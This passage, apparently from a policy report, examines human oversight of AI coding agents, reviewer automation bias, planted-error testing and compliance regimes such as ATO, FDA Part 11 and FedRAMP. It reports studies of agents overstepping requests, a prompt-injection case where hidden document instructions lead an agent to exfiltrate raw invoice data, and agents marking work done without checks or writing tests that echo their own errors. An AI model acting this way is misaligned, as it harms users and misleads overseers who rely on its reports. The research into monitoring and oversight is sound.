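Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, used such findings to criticize laws and policies that require human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), he surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. He argued that people are mostly unable to do the overseeing these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms seem legitimate, because being able to point to the human in charge gives a false sense of security. Green proposed that institutions should have to show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. He was writing about algorithms that inform official decisions, where people may disagree about the right answer. So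 far, experiments give little sign that people are better at overseeing agents, even though there is less to disagree about when a command would wipe a live database.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the checks participants could run but broke a written requirement. The researchers told participants plainly in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. By asking these reviewers how sure they were, an organisation would have learned almost nothing about whether they had fixed the defect.

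The same experiment may help explain why rare errors are so hard to catch. Participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it immediately followed a task the agent had visibly failed. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the exact size of the drop is unreliable, but real agents succeed many more times in a row. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a developer who answers a hundred approval prompts a day sees one every two weeks on average.

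Time matters too. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of that difference is the time it takes to repair a defect, but people who finish quickly have also had less chance to find one. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that people who review automated decisions on email accounts "are on a tight schedule", with many cases to get through.

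A company also can't rely on hiring careful people. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70% against 43%), even after the researchers controlled for how much each developer used agents. The data are self-reported, and knowing about past incidents probably doesn't cause carelessness, but the results suggest that emailing developers a warning about the latest incident would do little to help.

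However, automation bias is not universal. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with members of the public on an identification task with AI advice. Participants followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other, and both groups were more likely to disregard correct advice than to follow wrong advice. This may be because participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI system's. A user at a permission prompt sees the agent's proposal first, often before forming a view.

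### Better prompts, fewer prompts, whole plans

Defenders of human review reply that the permission prompt is a bad way to consult people because it interrupts them constantly and gives them almost nothing to judge by. Some evidence supports this view.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) opens with a case that an ordinary approval prompt can't handle. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, and some steps later it asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so the request seems fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

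The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
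| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The share of unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the first design to the last. Most of the gain came from giving people more facts. Arranging those facts well added a small gain that may have been due to chance. With the best design, people still approved a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a test where half the requests were unsafe and people had reason to stay alert. That design also doubled the review time, so a developer with a hundred prompts a day would spend 55 minutes on them instead of 27. Better prompts are therefore practical only if developers get far fewer of them.

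A classifier could reduce the number of prompts by passing routine actions and sending only doubtful ones to a person. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group judged every action. For another, a model passed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that overstepped. Seeing fewer prompts did not make people stricter. They approved 46% of the seven oversteps, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action.

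The prompts in Yan's experiment didn't state that the model had detected a problem, and some of the extra actions were mild. Most people let the agent phone the airport, but far fewer let it announce their travels in public. A third group wrote rules in advance and blocked the least, mainly because they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then said yes when asked.

Reviewing whole plans looks more promising than approving individual actions, but it may still miss dangers. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual prompts. A plan comes at a natural pause, it is written in ordinary language, and there is only one to review. In the everyday assistant built for *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users could also add, delete or split steps before the agent started. The 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but not that they catch dangers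 in them. A user may reject a plan because it is too elaborate or solves the wrong problem, and nobody seems to have repeated the 1,053-tester experiment with dangerous plans. A sound plan can also go wrong in execution. For example, an agent carrying out the step "Delete old branches" might delete branches that colleagues still use.

Another option is for people to review a selection of cases closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy on their own differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other only 29.6%. The benefit of a given amount of review therefore depends a good deal on which cases people see. Review after the event suits only reversible work, though. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, find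 fairly strong evidence that agents can help run networks safely when they only read and diagnose, but much weaker evidence when they change settings.

People may also catch different errors from those that software catches, which a simple count doesn't show. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recorded who found the errors in three laboratory experiments run by AI agents with a human scientist. The scientist detected only 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors. But in one case the scientist noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure, which led the agents to find a bias in how they were collecting data. The agents were good at finding faults in code and logs, while the scientist could tell when a result made no physical sense. Anthropic's testers had no such advantage because they knew nothing about the invented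 project that the agent didn't, but an engineer who knows the payment company's systems would have some.

### Testing a gate with planted errors

An organisation can measure how well its own gate works without settling this argument in general, by planting errors as Anthropic did with its testers. The payment company would write realistic harmful actions, such as a command that copies the customer table to an outside address. It would insert them at random among the ordinary prompts, make sure that approving them executes nothing, and count how many the reviewers stop. It should also count the harmless actions they reject, because a reviewer who refuses everything would stop every planted action.

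A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers stop planted commands. If they stop 40 of 50, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 67% to 89%. Even if they stop all 30 of 30, their true miss rate could be as high as about 10%. The company should keep early-session and late-session results separate, because an average would have hidden the fall from 17% to 5%.

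Comparing two reviewers only on real cases, without planting any, hides the dangerous commands that both miss. In Anthropic's data, the classifier caught 137 of the 143 commands that people caught (96%), so those cases alone would suggest that it misses about 4% of dangerous commands. It actually missed 11%, because the commands people caught were mostly easy for the classifier too. The 110 commands that both missed can be counted only because the total number of planted commands was known from the start.

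*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes several ways to measure human review. One is to track the share of planted faults that reviewers catch over time. Another is to compare how often reviewers overrule the machine with how often the machine is known to be wrong. If 2% of an agent's proposed actions are bad and its reviewer rejects only 0.1% of all proposals, the reviewer is missing at least 95% of the bad ones. The paper also proposes that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, and that they periodically do the task unaided to keep the skill to do it.

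Reviewers who know that some prompts contain planted errors will pay more attention, which improves safety but also inflates the measured detection rate, especially if the tests are frequent. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. A company that wants an accurate figure should plant few errors and take them from its own past incidents, while one that mainly wants to keep reviewers alert can plant more. If software filters what reviewers see, the errors have to be planted before the filter. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that staff at leading AI developers review only some of the cases that AI monitors flag, often after other AI agents have reviewed them first. Testing only those staff would not show what the monitors let through.

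The legal question is whether such a test should be compulsory. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias and to stop the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to check this. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training and has a stop button, or test whether the overseer notices wrong outputs and steps in. Checklists cost far less than tests but may certify oversight that doesn't work. Test results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and it is unclear how often an organisation would have to repeat the tests as its models and staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with a test where the checklist leaves doubt. *The safety failures we are not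 instrumenting* (2026) goes further and proposes replacing the claim that a human is involved with explicit tests of whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to say no. The permission prompts in Anthropic's experiment would have satisfied a checklist that asked only whether a person approves each command.

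## From paper files to machine-generated evidence

Many organisations require a formal approval, on top of any code review, before a whole system goes into use. The approver usually bases the decision on a file that other people have assembled. The US government calls this approval an authorization to operate (ATO), and in 2026 the Pentagon began trying out AI agents that write parts of the file.

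### What an authorizing official signs

A US federal agency needs an authorization to operate (ATO) before it runs an information system. An authorizing official, who is a senior government leader, judges whether the risk of running the system is acceptable and signs if it is. The duty comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, and the procedure comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), follows the procedure through a hypothetical case in which a military program manager wants to buy drone swarm software from a commercial vendor.

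The manager first classifies the system by the sensitivity of its information. The classification determines which security controls apply, such as encryption, access rules and staff procedures. NIST's catalogue lists more than 1,000 controls, and most military systems must meet several hundred. The vendor puts the required controls in place and uploads evidence for each one, including scan results, access policies and written descriptions. Assessors then check the evidence. At the federal health agency CMS, they first write a plan listing the controls they will examine and their methods, and afterwards send a report to the authorizing official, according to CMS's *RMH Chapter 4 Security Assessment Authorization*.

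By NIST's definition, the file that reaches the official contains at least an executive summary, a security plan, a privacy plan, assessments of the security and privacy controls, and "plans of action and milestones". These milestone plans list known weaknesses and the team's deadlines for fixing them. Officials often accept weaknesses along with a schedule for fixing them, so an ATO doesn't certify that a system is secure.

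According to NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, the purpose of this step is accountability. Under the relevant control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CA-6*, senior officials "explicitly accept the risk" to the organisation's operations and assets. The Aerospace Corporation's model requirements for space systems add that these officials must be federal employees. Outside contractors may assess a system, but Carroll notes that they can't accept the risk on the government's behalf. The acceptance covers only one use of the software, with particular staff and procedures, so a second unit that wants the same software for a different mission needs its own ATO.

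### Why an authorization can take two years

The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, says an ATO can take as long as two years, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. Carroll searched public and internal government records and found no data on how long the process takes, overall or at any stage. A cybersecurity firm that surveyed 20 of its own projects found timelines of up to 36 months. The starting point also varies, since program managers count from the award of the contract and officials count from the day a complete file arrives.

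Carroll argues that newcomers lose much of the time before anyone assesses their system. No directory shows which official may authorize which kind of system. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, who use different forms and procedures. Some keep their forms on internal portals that applicants can't open. More than half of the firm's 20 projects ran late because staff were waiting for credentials or access. Few officials write down which controls they care about most, and Carroll compares the applicant's position to taking an exam without a syllabus. Finished files wait in a queue because one official may have only a handful of staff to handle hundreds of systems.

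Officials answer for security breaches but not for delays, so asking for one more document is always safer for them. Congress tried to correct this in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which requires time limits and written reasons for delays. *Operation Vulcan Logic*, a page from the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), points out that delays also harm security by keeping older and often less secure systems in use. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because software fixes were waiting for an ATO.

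The process is long but not necessarily thorough. Some assessments consist of a phone call and others of a physical audit. Assessors who don't know the technology have asked for hardware documents that make no sense for a cloud system. Officials who don't understand a system technically tend to judge it by its paperwork, and to approve it more readily if the file "looks right", however secure the system is.

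### Authorizing the pipeline instead of each version

An authorization to operate (ATO) describes a system at one moment, but the software soon changes. In 2018 Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, obtained a continuous authorization, which covers the deployment pipeline instead of a fixed version of the software. If an update passes the pipeline's checks, developers can release it without applying for a new ATO.

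The U.S. Army's *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024) requires a system seeking continuous authorization to have an existing ATO, a certified pipeline, and monitoring that collects the security logs and displays them against thresholds the authorizing official has approved. The official might, for example, allow a serious vulnerability to stay open for up to seven days, and would see on a dashboard when one had passed that limit. A person still accepts the risk, but by setting the limits instead of reading a file for every version.

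*Software Acquisition*, a guide from the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University (DAU), tells programs to design automated security testing and monitoring to support continuous authorization as far as practicable. Teams can also build on a platform that the government has already authorized, which can cover more than 80% of an application's controls. But continuous authorization starts from an existing authorization to operate (ATO), so it doesn't help a newcomer who is still looking for an authorizing official. Carroll observes that nearly every claim of an "ATO in a day" comes from a program that had already built its pipeline and knew its authorizing official.

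### What the Pentagon's AI pilots automate

Stanley wants generative AI to do "a lot of the compliance tasks" and write the documents that people now type by hand. The Pentagon is piloting agents for this. The Army is working on a different part of the process, and on 23 October 2026 it opened Project Gatekeeper, which lets vendors submit their code for automated security checks before they have a contract (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). The Army's acting chief information officer, Gabe Chiulli, wants companies to get a "green check mark" within minutes.

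Gatekeeper went live without frontier AI models. *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper* (Harper, 2026) reports that Chiulli said in November the models would arrive in the next quarter, beginning with OpenAI's. The Army first wants to decide what the models should check, because conventional scanners already cover a good deal. Chiulli describes the check mark as an initial vetting. An ATO also depends on who will use the software and how, which a scan of the vendor's code can't establish.

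*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Department of War instruction in force since 8 September 2026, requires all software on the department's networks to come with machine-readable evidence of its components, how it was built and how secure it is. Authorizing officials must accept standard evidence from the department's software platforms instead of repeating the assessment. The instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires teams to record which models and versions they used to generate or test software.

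| Task | Who or what does it in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Writing compliance documents | Mostly people; the Pentagon is piloting AI agents |
| Checking a vendor's code before a contract | Automated tools in Gatekeeper; the Army plans to add AI models |
| Testing a system's resistance to attack | Automated tests, plus periodic independent tests by the government |
| Approving AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions | A person |
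| Accepting the risk of running the system | The authorizing official |

If Carroll is right about where the time goes, agents that write documents will help newcomers less than Stanley hopes. Suppose a first ATO takes 24 months, and the team spends four of them writing. An agent that wrote everything instantly would cut the total to 20 months. Faster writing would also send more files to the same officials, lengthening their queues.

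Automated writing also makes a file's presentation less informative to the busy officials who have relied on it. A complete, well-organised file was always a poor guide to security, but it used to suggest that a team had put in some work. An AI agent can produce such a file as easily for a badly secured system as for a good one, so officials will need evidence that comes directly from the system, such as test results and logs.

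### CSET's proposals and their risks

Carroll's first proposal, which needs hardly any AI, is that agencies publish which official may authorize what and which controls are critical. A program manager could then put the critical controls into the contract. In a 2021 government audit, three of five weapon programs had awarded contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. The second proposal is to use a common machine-readable format, NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language, so that one official's software can read a file prepared for another official.

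The third proposal changes what counts as evidence. Once a system meets the critical controls, Carroll would stop treating the remaining ones as a checklist and have AI agents attack the system continuously, as a hostile hacker would. When one agency's files contain a new finding about a shared component, such as a cloud service, other AI agents would pass it to everyone who depends on that component. Finally, an ATO from any military or intelligence official would be valid across the military and intelligence services for defined classes of system, much as FedRAMP already lets agencies share assessments of unclassified cloud services. The scheme would exclude nuclear command systems and a few others.

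Carroll warns that agents gathering vulnerability reports from across the government would create a single store of weaknesses that an attacker would want. Staff might also trust the agents' results too readily or lose the habit of thinking for themselves, and the agents may be wrong. Carroll therefore wants a trial on low-impact, unclassified systems before any agent shares assessments between agencies. In response to the other worries, Carroll says that assessors already check off controls they don't understand.

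That reply is reasonable, but nobody has measured how often either method misses a serious weakness. The plan also has compliance staff supervise AI attackers, and the experiments on permission prompts give little reason to think people do this well. A successful attack is strong evidence because staff can repeat it, but an official accepting the risk would have to rely on a report that the agents found nothing, which is much weaker evidence.

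### Electronic signatures in drug and device manufacturing

Drug and device makers have had rules for electronic sign-off since 1997, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued 21 CFR Part 11. The rule lets a company keep required records electronically if it meets certain conditions. The system must keep a secure, time-stamped audit trail of who created, changed or deleted a record, and changes may not hide earlier entries. A signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. The company must link each signature to its record so that nobody can copy it to another record.

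Under Part 11, each electronic signature must belong to one person, whose identity the company has verified, and only that person may use it. An AI agent can therefore prepare a batch record for a drug but can't sign it. If a supervisor gave an agent a password so that it could approve records overnight, every signature it made would break the rule, even though the audit trail would look perfect.

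The FDA has meanwhile been reducing the paperwork. Its *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) covers software that companies use to make medical devices or run their quality systems, not software inside the devices themselves. The nonbinding guidance recommends matching the effort of testing and documentation to the risk. A program that controls the sterilisation of implants would need much more evidence than one that schedules staff training. Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes computer software assurance guidance for production and quality system software*, which discusses the September 2025 version that the current one replaced, highlights the "least-burdensome approach" to documentation and the option of keeping it digitally.

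Annex 11 of the European Union's rules for making medicines covers computer systems. In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft revision with fuller rules on audit trails, access and electronic signatures, together with a draft Annex 22 on AI, and took comments until October. The draft Annex 22 is considerably stricter than the Pentagon's instruction. It covers only models that no longer learn in use and always give the same output for the same input. It advises against using generative AI for critical tasks, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. If generative AI is used for other tasks, trained staff must make sure that its output is suitable. The draft also requires companies to keep test data away from the people who train the model, so that they cannot fit the model to the test. The final wording of both annexes may differ.

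### The EU AI Act's file and logs

When the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin to apply, providers will have to write technical documentation before a system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The documentation must describe the system's purpose, design, training data, risk management, human oversight and tests, and providers must keep it for ten years. Providers may use an AI system to draft it, but test reports must be dated and signed by the people responsible.

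High-risk systems must also log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that others can trace risky situations and monitor how the system works. Logs for some systems that identify people remotely by face or other bodily features must include who checked the results. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. A job applicant whom a hiring system rejected in January and who complains in September might therefore find that the log of the decision has been deleted, even though the general documentation is kept for ten years.

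None of these rules requires paper. The AI Act accepts electronic documentation and an electronic signature on the provider's declaration of conformity, and Part 11 treats a valid electronic signature as equal to a handwritten one. The Pentagon's instruction requires machine-readable evidence. The requirements for a person to sign remain, though not for every step.

### What a signed build record proves

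A file may describe one version of a program while another version runs. Provenance attestations, signed records of how a build service made a piece of software, address this problem. The Pentagon's instruction requires Defense Department components to produce these attestations for all the software it covers.

The method relies on a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can construct a different file with the same hash. In the widely used SLSA format, the build service writes a statement that contains the hash of the finished package, the location and exact version of the source code, and its own identity. It then signs the statement with a secret key. At SLSA's stricter levels, developers and their build scripts can't access that key, so an agent that writes code can't forge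 the statement.

Before the payment company's servers install a new package with the refund limit, a program computes the package's hash, compares it with the one in the statement, and checks the signature with the build service's public key. It also checks that the source version is the one the reviewers approved. If everything matches, the company knows that the package came from the approved code and that nobody altered it on the way. The checks don't show whether the code is right. If the agent had written 2,000 euros instead of 200 and a reviewer had missed it, the attestation would still be valid.

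Companies can protect their logs in a similar way. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) describes a prototype that stores an agent's actions in a ledger where each entry includes the hash of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks every later hash. Verifying about five months of one developer's agent activity took a third of a second. Someone who controls the whole ledger could still alter an entry and recompute the later hashes, so a company should regularly store the latest hash somewhere the agent and its users can't change it.

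Complete logs also carry risks. In the raw logs from which Khan and K S built the ledger, 1,326 records contained what looked like passwords or access keys, and the agents themselves had repeated many of these credentials. The prototype therefore leaves out message and file contents. The researchers also found that 40 of the 3,548 edits agents requested never took effect. A log that recorded requests without their results would show all 40 as changes to the code.

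### When an agent writes its own evidence

A signed, unaltered record may still contain a poor test. The main objection to machine-generated evidence is that the same AI agent may write the code, the tests and the test report, leaving people to judge its work only by evidence it produced.

Defenders of automated evidence reply that a gate can ignore what the agent says and require a check that is newer than the change and tied to it. Khan and K S count a task as verified only if a check passed, ran after the last edit, and used the files that the task produced. If anyone edits those files again, the task goes back to "claimed done". This prevents two common problems, accepting a test that passed before the agent's last change and accepting a test that didn't use the task's files.

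Khan and K S also measured how often agents fail to meet a looser version of this standard, which accepts any check after the last edit. They analysed 45 work sessions with GitHub's Copilot, held between April and October 2026, and divided them into episodes, each running from one human message to the next. Agents edited code in 893 episodes, and a set of rules flagged 224 of these (25.1%) as ending without a check. One of the researchers examined samples and found that the rules were right in 25 of 30 flagged episodes and 29 of 30 unflagged ones. Correcting for these errors gives an estimate that 23.4% of episodes with code edits ended without a check, with a plausible range of 17.1% to 35.7%.

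Agents also marked items on their own to-do lists as completed. For 186 (57.8%) of the 322 completed items that involved edits, the agent did no check between making the edit and marking the item done. This figure probably overstates the problem, because an agent may mark several items done and then test them together.

All 45 sessions came from one researcher's computer at Intel, so the percentages may not apply to other developers or other agents. The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as a check. The first version of the rules flagged 42.1% of episodes because it didn't count some of the informal ways agents try out their work. But even at the lowest plausible figure, about one episode in six ended unchecked, and a manager who read only the agents' reports would not have known which ones.

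The remaining episodes are less reassuring than they look. Only 4.5% of the checks were formal tests. In most cases the agent ran the program it had changed or looked at the resulting page, and it chose what to run. Khan and K S call these checks independent because they are separate from the agent's claim that it has finished, but they don't provide a second opinion because the same agent performs them.

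The definition does not rule out a test that repeats the code's error. An agent that puts the same wrong refund limit into its code and its test can meet every condition by running the test on the right file after its last edit. A build service could sign the result, and an authorizing official could receive it in a machine-readable file within minutes.

Catching this requires a standard of correctness that comes from somewhere other than the agent. The Pentagon's independent government tests meet this requirement, as does the rule in the draft Annex 22 that separates test data from training. Both take time and staff, which the automation was supposed to save, but the independent part can be small. Before the agent starts, the product manager could write one test that checks that a claim of 201 euros goes to a member of staff, and store it where the agent can run it but not edit it.

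## Approving a class of changes in advance

In 2026 FedRAMP, the US programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies, replaced individual sign-off with advance approval for most changes that affect security. The FDA uses a narrower form of advance approval for medical devices that contain AI.

### A rule for the refund limit

Suppose the payment company gives its agent advance approval to adjust the automatic refund limit. The company's rule has to define the permitted changes: a new value between 0 and 250 euros in one settings field, with nothing else in the same pull request. The rule also requires that the product manager's own test pass and that fraud losses over the past 30 days be below 0.2% of refunds. The head of payments approves the rule for six months and answers for the changes made under it. The pipeline records each change, with the old and new values, the test results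 and the version of the rule that allowed it.

The rule also has to list the conditions that send a change back for individual sign-off. These should include a value above 250 euros, a failed test, two rollbacks within a month, and a missing fraud figure. The missing figure is the easiest to forget. If the fraud report fails to arrive one night and the pipeline treats the gap as zero losses, it will approve a change when nobody knows what the losses are.

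Whoever approves a class of changes has to consider the worst change it permits, which may be very different from the one that prompted the approval. If 400 claims a day fall between 50 and 250 euros and average 150, the rule lets an agent commit the company to 60,000 euros a day in refunds that staff used to check. The head of payments may find that acceptable, but should work out the figure before signing.

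### DORA's findings on outside approval

Much of the case against approving every change individually comes from DORA's surveys, which linked outside approval to slower delivery but not to fewer failed changes. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, by DORA's founders Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, also found that teams with outside approval took longer to recover from failures. Teams that relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process, performed better. Requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes made no measurable difference. In DORA's 2019 survey, respondents with a heavy outside approval process were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers.

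However, these surveys measured the share of changes that failed, not how severe the failures were. A board that prevented one disaster in a thousand releases would barely affect that share, but might well be worth having. The results are good evidence against sending everyday changes to a board, but weak evidence about whether boards prevent rare, severe failures.

In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption went with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability, which reflects how often releases fail or need unplanned repairs, and a 1.5% fall in the speed and volume of delivery. In 2025, AI adoption went with faster delivery but still with lower stability. These results don't show that approval boards work, because DORA did not test whether the boards would have caught the extra failures. They do suggest that tests good enough for human developers may be too weak for a team that uses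 a lot of AI.

### FedRAMP's old change requests

Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), agencies share one security assessment of a cloud service, but each still issues its own authorization to operate (ATO). FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that far too many people mistook FedRAMP's approval for a blanket acceptance of risk across the government, so FedRAMP now calls the approval a "certification".

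Under the old process, which FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* preserves for reference, a cloud provider could carry out routine maintenance freely but needed permission for larger changes likely to affect security. To replace one database product with another, for example, the provider first discussed the risks with the agency's authorizing official. It then wrote a formal request and hired an independent assessor, who drew up a test plan. The official had to approve both the request and the plan before the provider could make the change. Afterwards the assessor tested the result and wrote a report, and the official made a second decision, whether to accept the change or make the provider fix the problems or roll back.

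Mondaq's *FedRAMP 20x Update on Significant Change Process and Assessment Scope Standards* (2025) adds that providers had to give 30 days' notice, and that an agency could suspend or revoke the authorization of any provider that failed to ask.

In April 2025, FedRAMP's *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard*, a draft for public comment, called this process a "devastating bottleneck". The process raised costs, discouraged security improvements and led companies to run separate versions of their services for the government. One agency could also hold up an improvement that other agencies wanted. FedRAMP argued that an official who authorizes a cloud service knows it will keep changing, so the authorization already includes permission for most changes.

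Officials who signed when the rules entitled them to a say over each change did not clearly agree to approve a class of changes in advance. FedRAMP partly addressed this problem during the transition. According to its *Rev5 Balance Improvement Releases*, existing providers that wanted to switch early needed the agreement of every agency actively using their service.

### Four types of change

FedRAMP opened the new process to existing providers in February, aiming for a majority to adopt it by the end of the year (*Delivering Significant Change*, 2026). In June, the programme made the process part of its Consolidated Rules. Providers now sort each significant change, meaning one likely to substantively affect security or privacy, into one of four types. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets the notice requirements for each type.

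| Type of change | Examples | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Normal patches, firewall updates, adding capacity | No notice |
| Adaptive | Replacing a component with a similar one; adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Notify within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Moving large amounts of federal data to another data centre; training AI on federal customers' data | Notify 30 and 10 business days before starting, within 5 after finishing, and within 5 after verification |
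| Certification class change | Moving the whole service to a different security class | Get a new assessment; a notification is not enough |

Routine changes often happen with no person involved. For adaptive and transformative changes, the notification must explain why the provider chose that type, describe the change and its effect on customers, include an impact analysis, and give the approver's name and title. Providers must keep 12 months of notifications in both human-readable and machine-readable formats. A person therefore still approves the larger changes, but that person now usually works for the provider rather than the government.

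Thirty business days, or six weeks, gives an agency time to object to a transformative change or prepare to leave the service, but the agency can't veto the change unless its contract allows it. The agency may not hear about an adaptive change until two weeks after the work is done. Staff at an agency that uses a cloud AI service could be working with a newly added model before anyone has told the agency's security office.

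In an emergency, a provider may make even a transformative change without advance notice, but it must supply the notifications and complete the assessment afterwards.

The final rules are looser than the April 2025 draft. Under the draft, no transformative change could proceed unless an independent assessor agreed, and providers were to delay or roll back a change if it pushed unmitigated risk past their documented thresholds. The final notification rules contain no such rollback provision. Under them, providers "should" have an assessor review the plan, but only where a security decision needs human validation. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) explains that "should" allows a provider to do otherwise if it weighs the consequences and documents its decision.

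### Automated indicators and corrective plans

FedRAMP expects automated checks to do some of the work that officials used to do. Under 20x, its newer route to certification, a provider must show that it has certain security capabilities and keeps checking them. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists four for managing changes. The provider logs and monitors every modification, automates testing throughout deployment, and keeps reviewing whether its change procedures work. Wherever reasonable, it also replaces a running component with a new build from version-controlled files. Requiring a rebuild prevents engineers from editing a live server by hand, which would bypass the pipeline's tests and might leave no record.

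Another indicator requires providers to manage settings automatically and continually review them for drift from the approved ones. In the pilot version of the rules, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required providers to revalidate the indicators for machines at least every seven or every three days, depending on the security level, and those for people and procedures at least every three months.

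Such checks can detect that a server no longer matches its approved settings, but not that a provider has filed a transformative change as an adaptive one, because telling the two apart requires a judgement about risk.

If FedRAMP no longer trusts a provider, it can use a formal corrective action plan to require the provider to wait longer than the usual notice period, to submit significant changes for approval, or both. In July 2026 it began marking services under such a plan on its public marketplace, so agencies can see which providers are restricted (FedRAMP, 2026). The power to withdraw advance approval is useful because a regulator would otherwise have to either tolerate careless changes or end the service's certification.

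The Consolidated Rules took effect on 4 July 2026, but the notification rules become compulsory in stages. They distinguish 20x from Rev5, the older route that most existing services used.

| | 20x | Rev5 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for a new certification from | 4 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Needed to keep an existing one from | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Grace period ends | At the first independent assessment started after 1 January 2027 | 1 June 2027 |

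According to FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines*, the programme will take no new Rev5 applications from 11 June 2027. All remaining grace periods under the Consolidated Rules end on 1 February 2028, and the rules expire by 31 December 2028. No service had full 20x certification at Class C, formerly called moderate, until 2 November 2026. It is too early to know whether services certified this way have more security failures than those whose officials approved each change.

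### Change plans for medical devices

FedRAMP wrote one set of four types for all cloud services, while the FDA approves a separate list of changes for each device. A manufacturer would often have to apply to the FDA again each time it wanted to retrain the AI in a medical device. It can instead include a predetermined change control plan in an application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that once the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the covered updates without applying again. The FDA published final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

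In the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts: a description of each intended modification; the manufacturer's methods for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance; and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, all of which must keep the device within its intended use. The plan must also specify whether software or people will release each update. The FDA is willing to consider automatic releases, preferably within stated limits.

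Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, has such a plan. It guides medical staff without specialist ultrasound training as they take images of the heart. For this type of device, the FDA requires a protocol that states how large a future change could be before it might affect safety, and gives the measures and acceptance criteria for testing smaller changes. Under the later guidance, a plan for software like this could cover retraining on more heart scans or supporting another maker's ultrasound machine, but using the software to examine lungs would need a new application.

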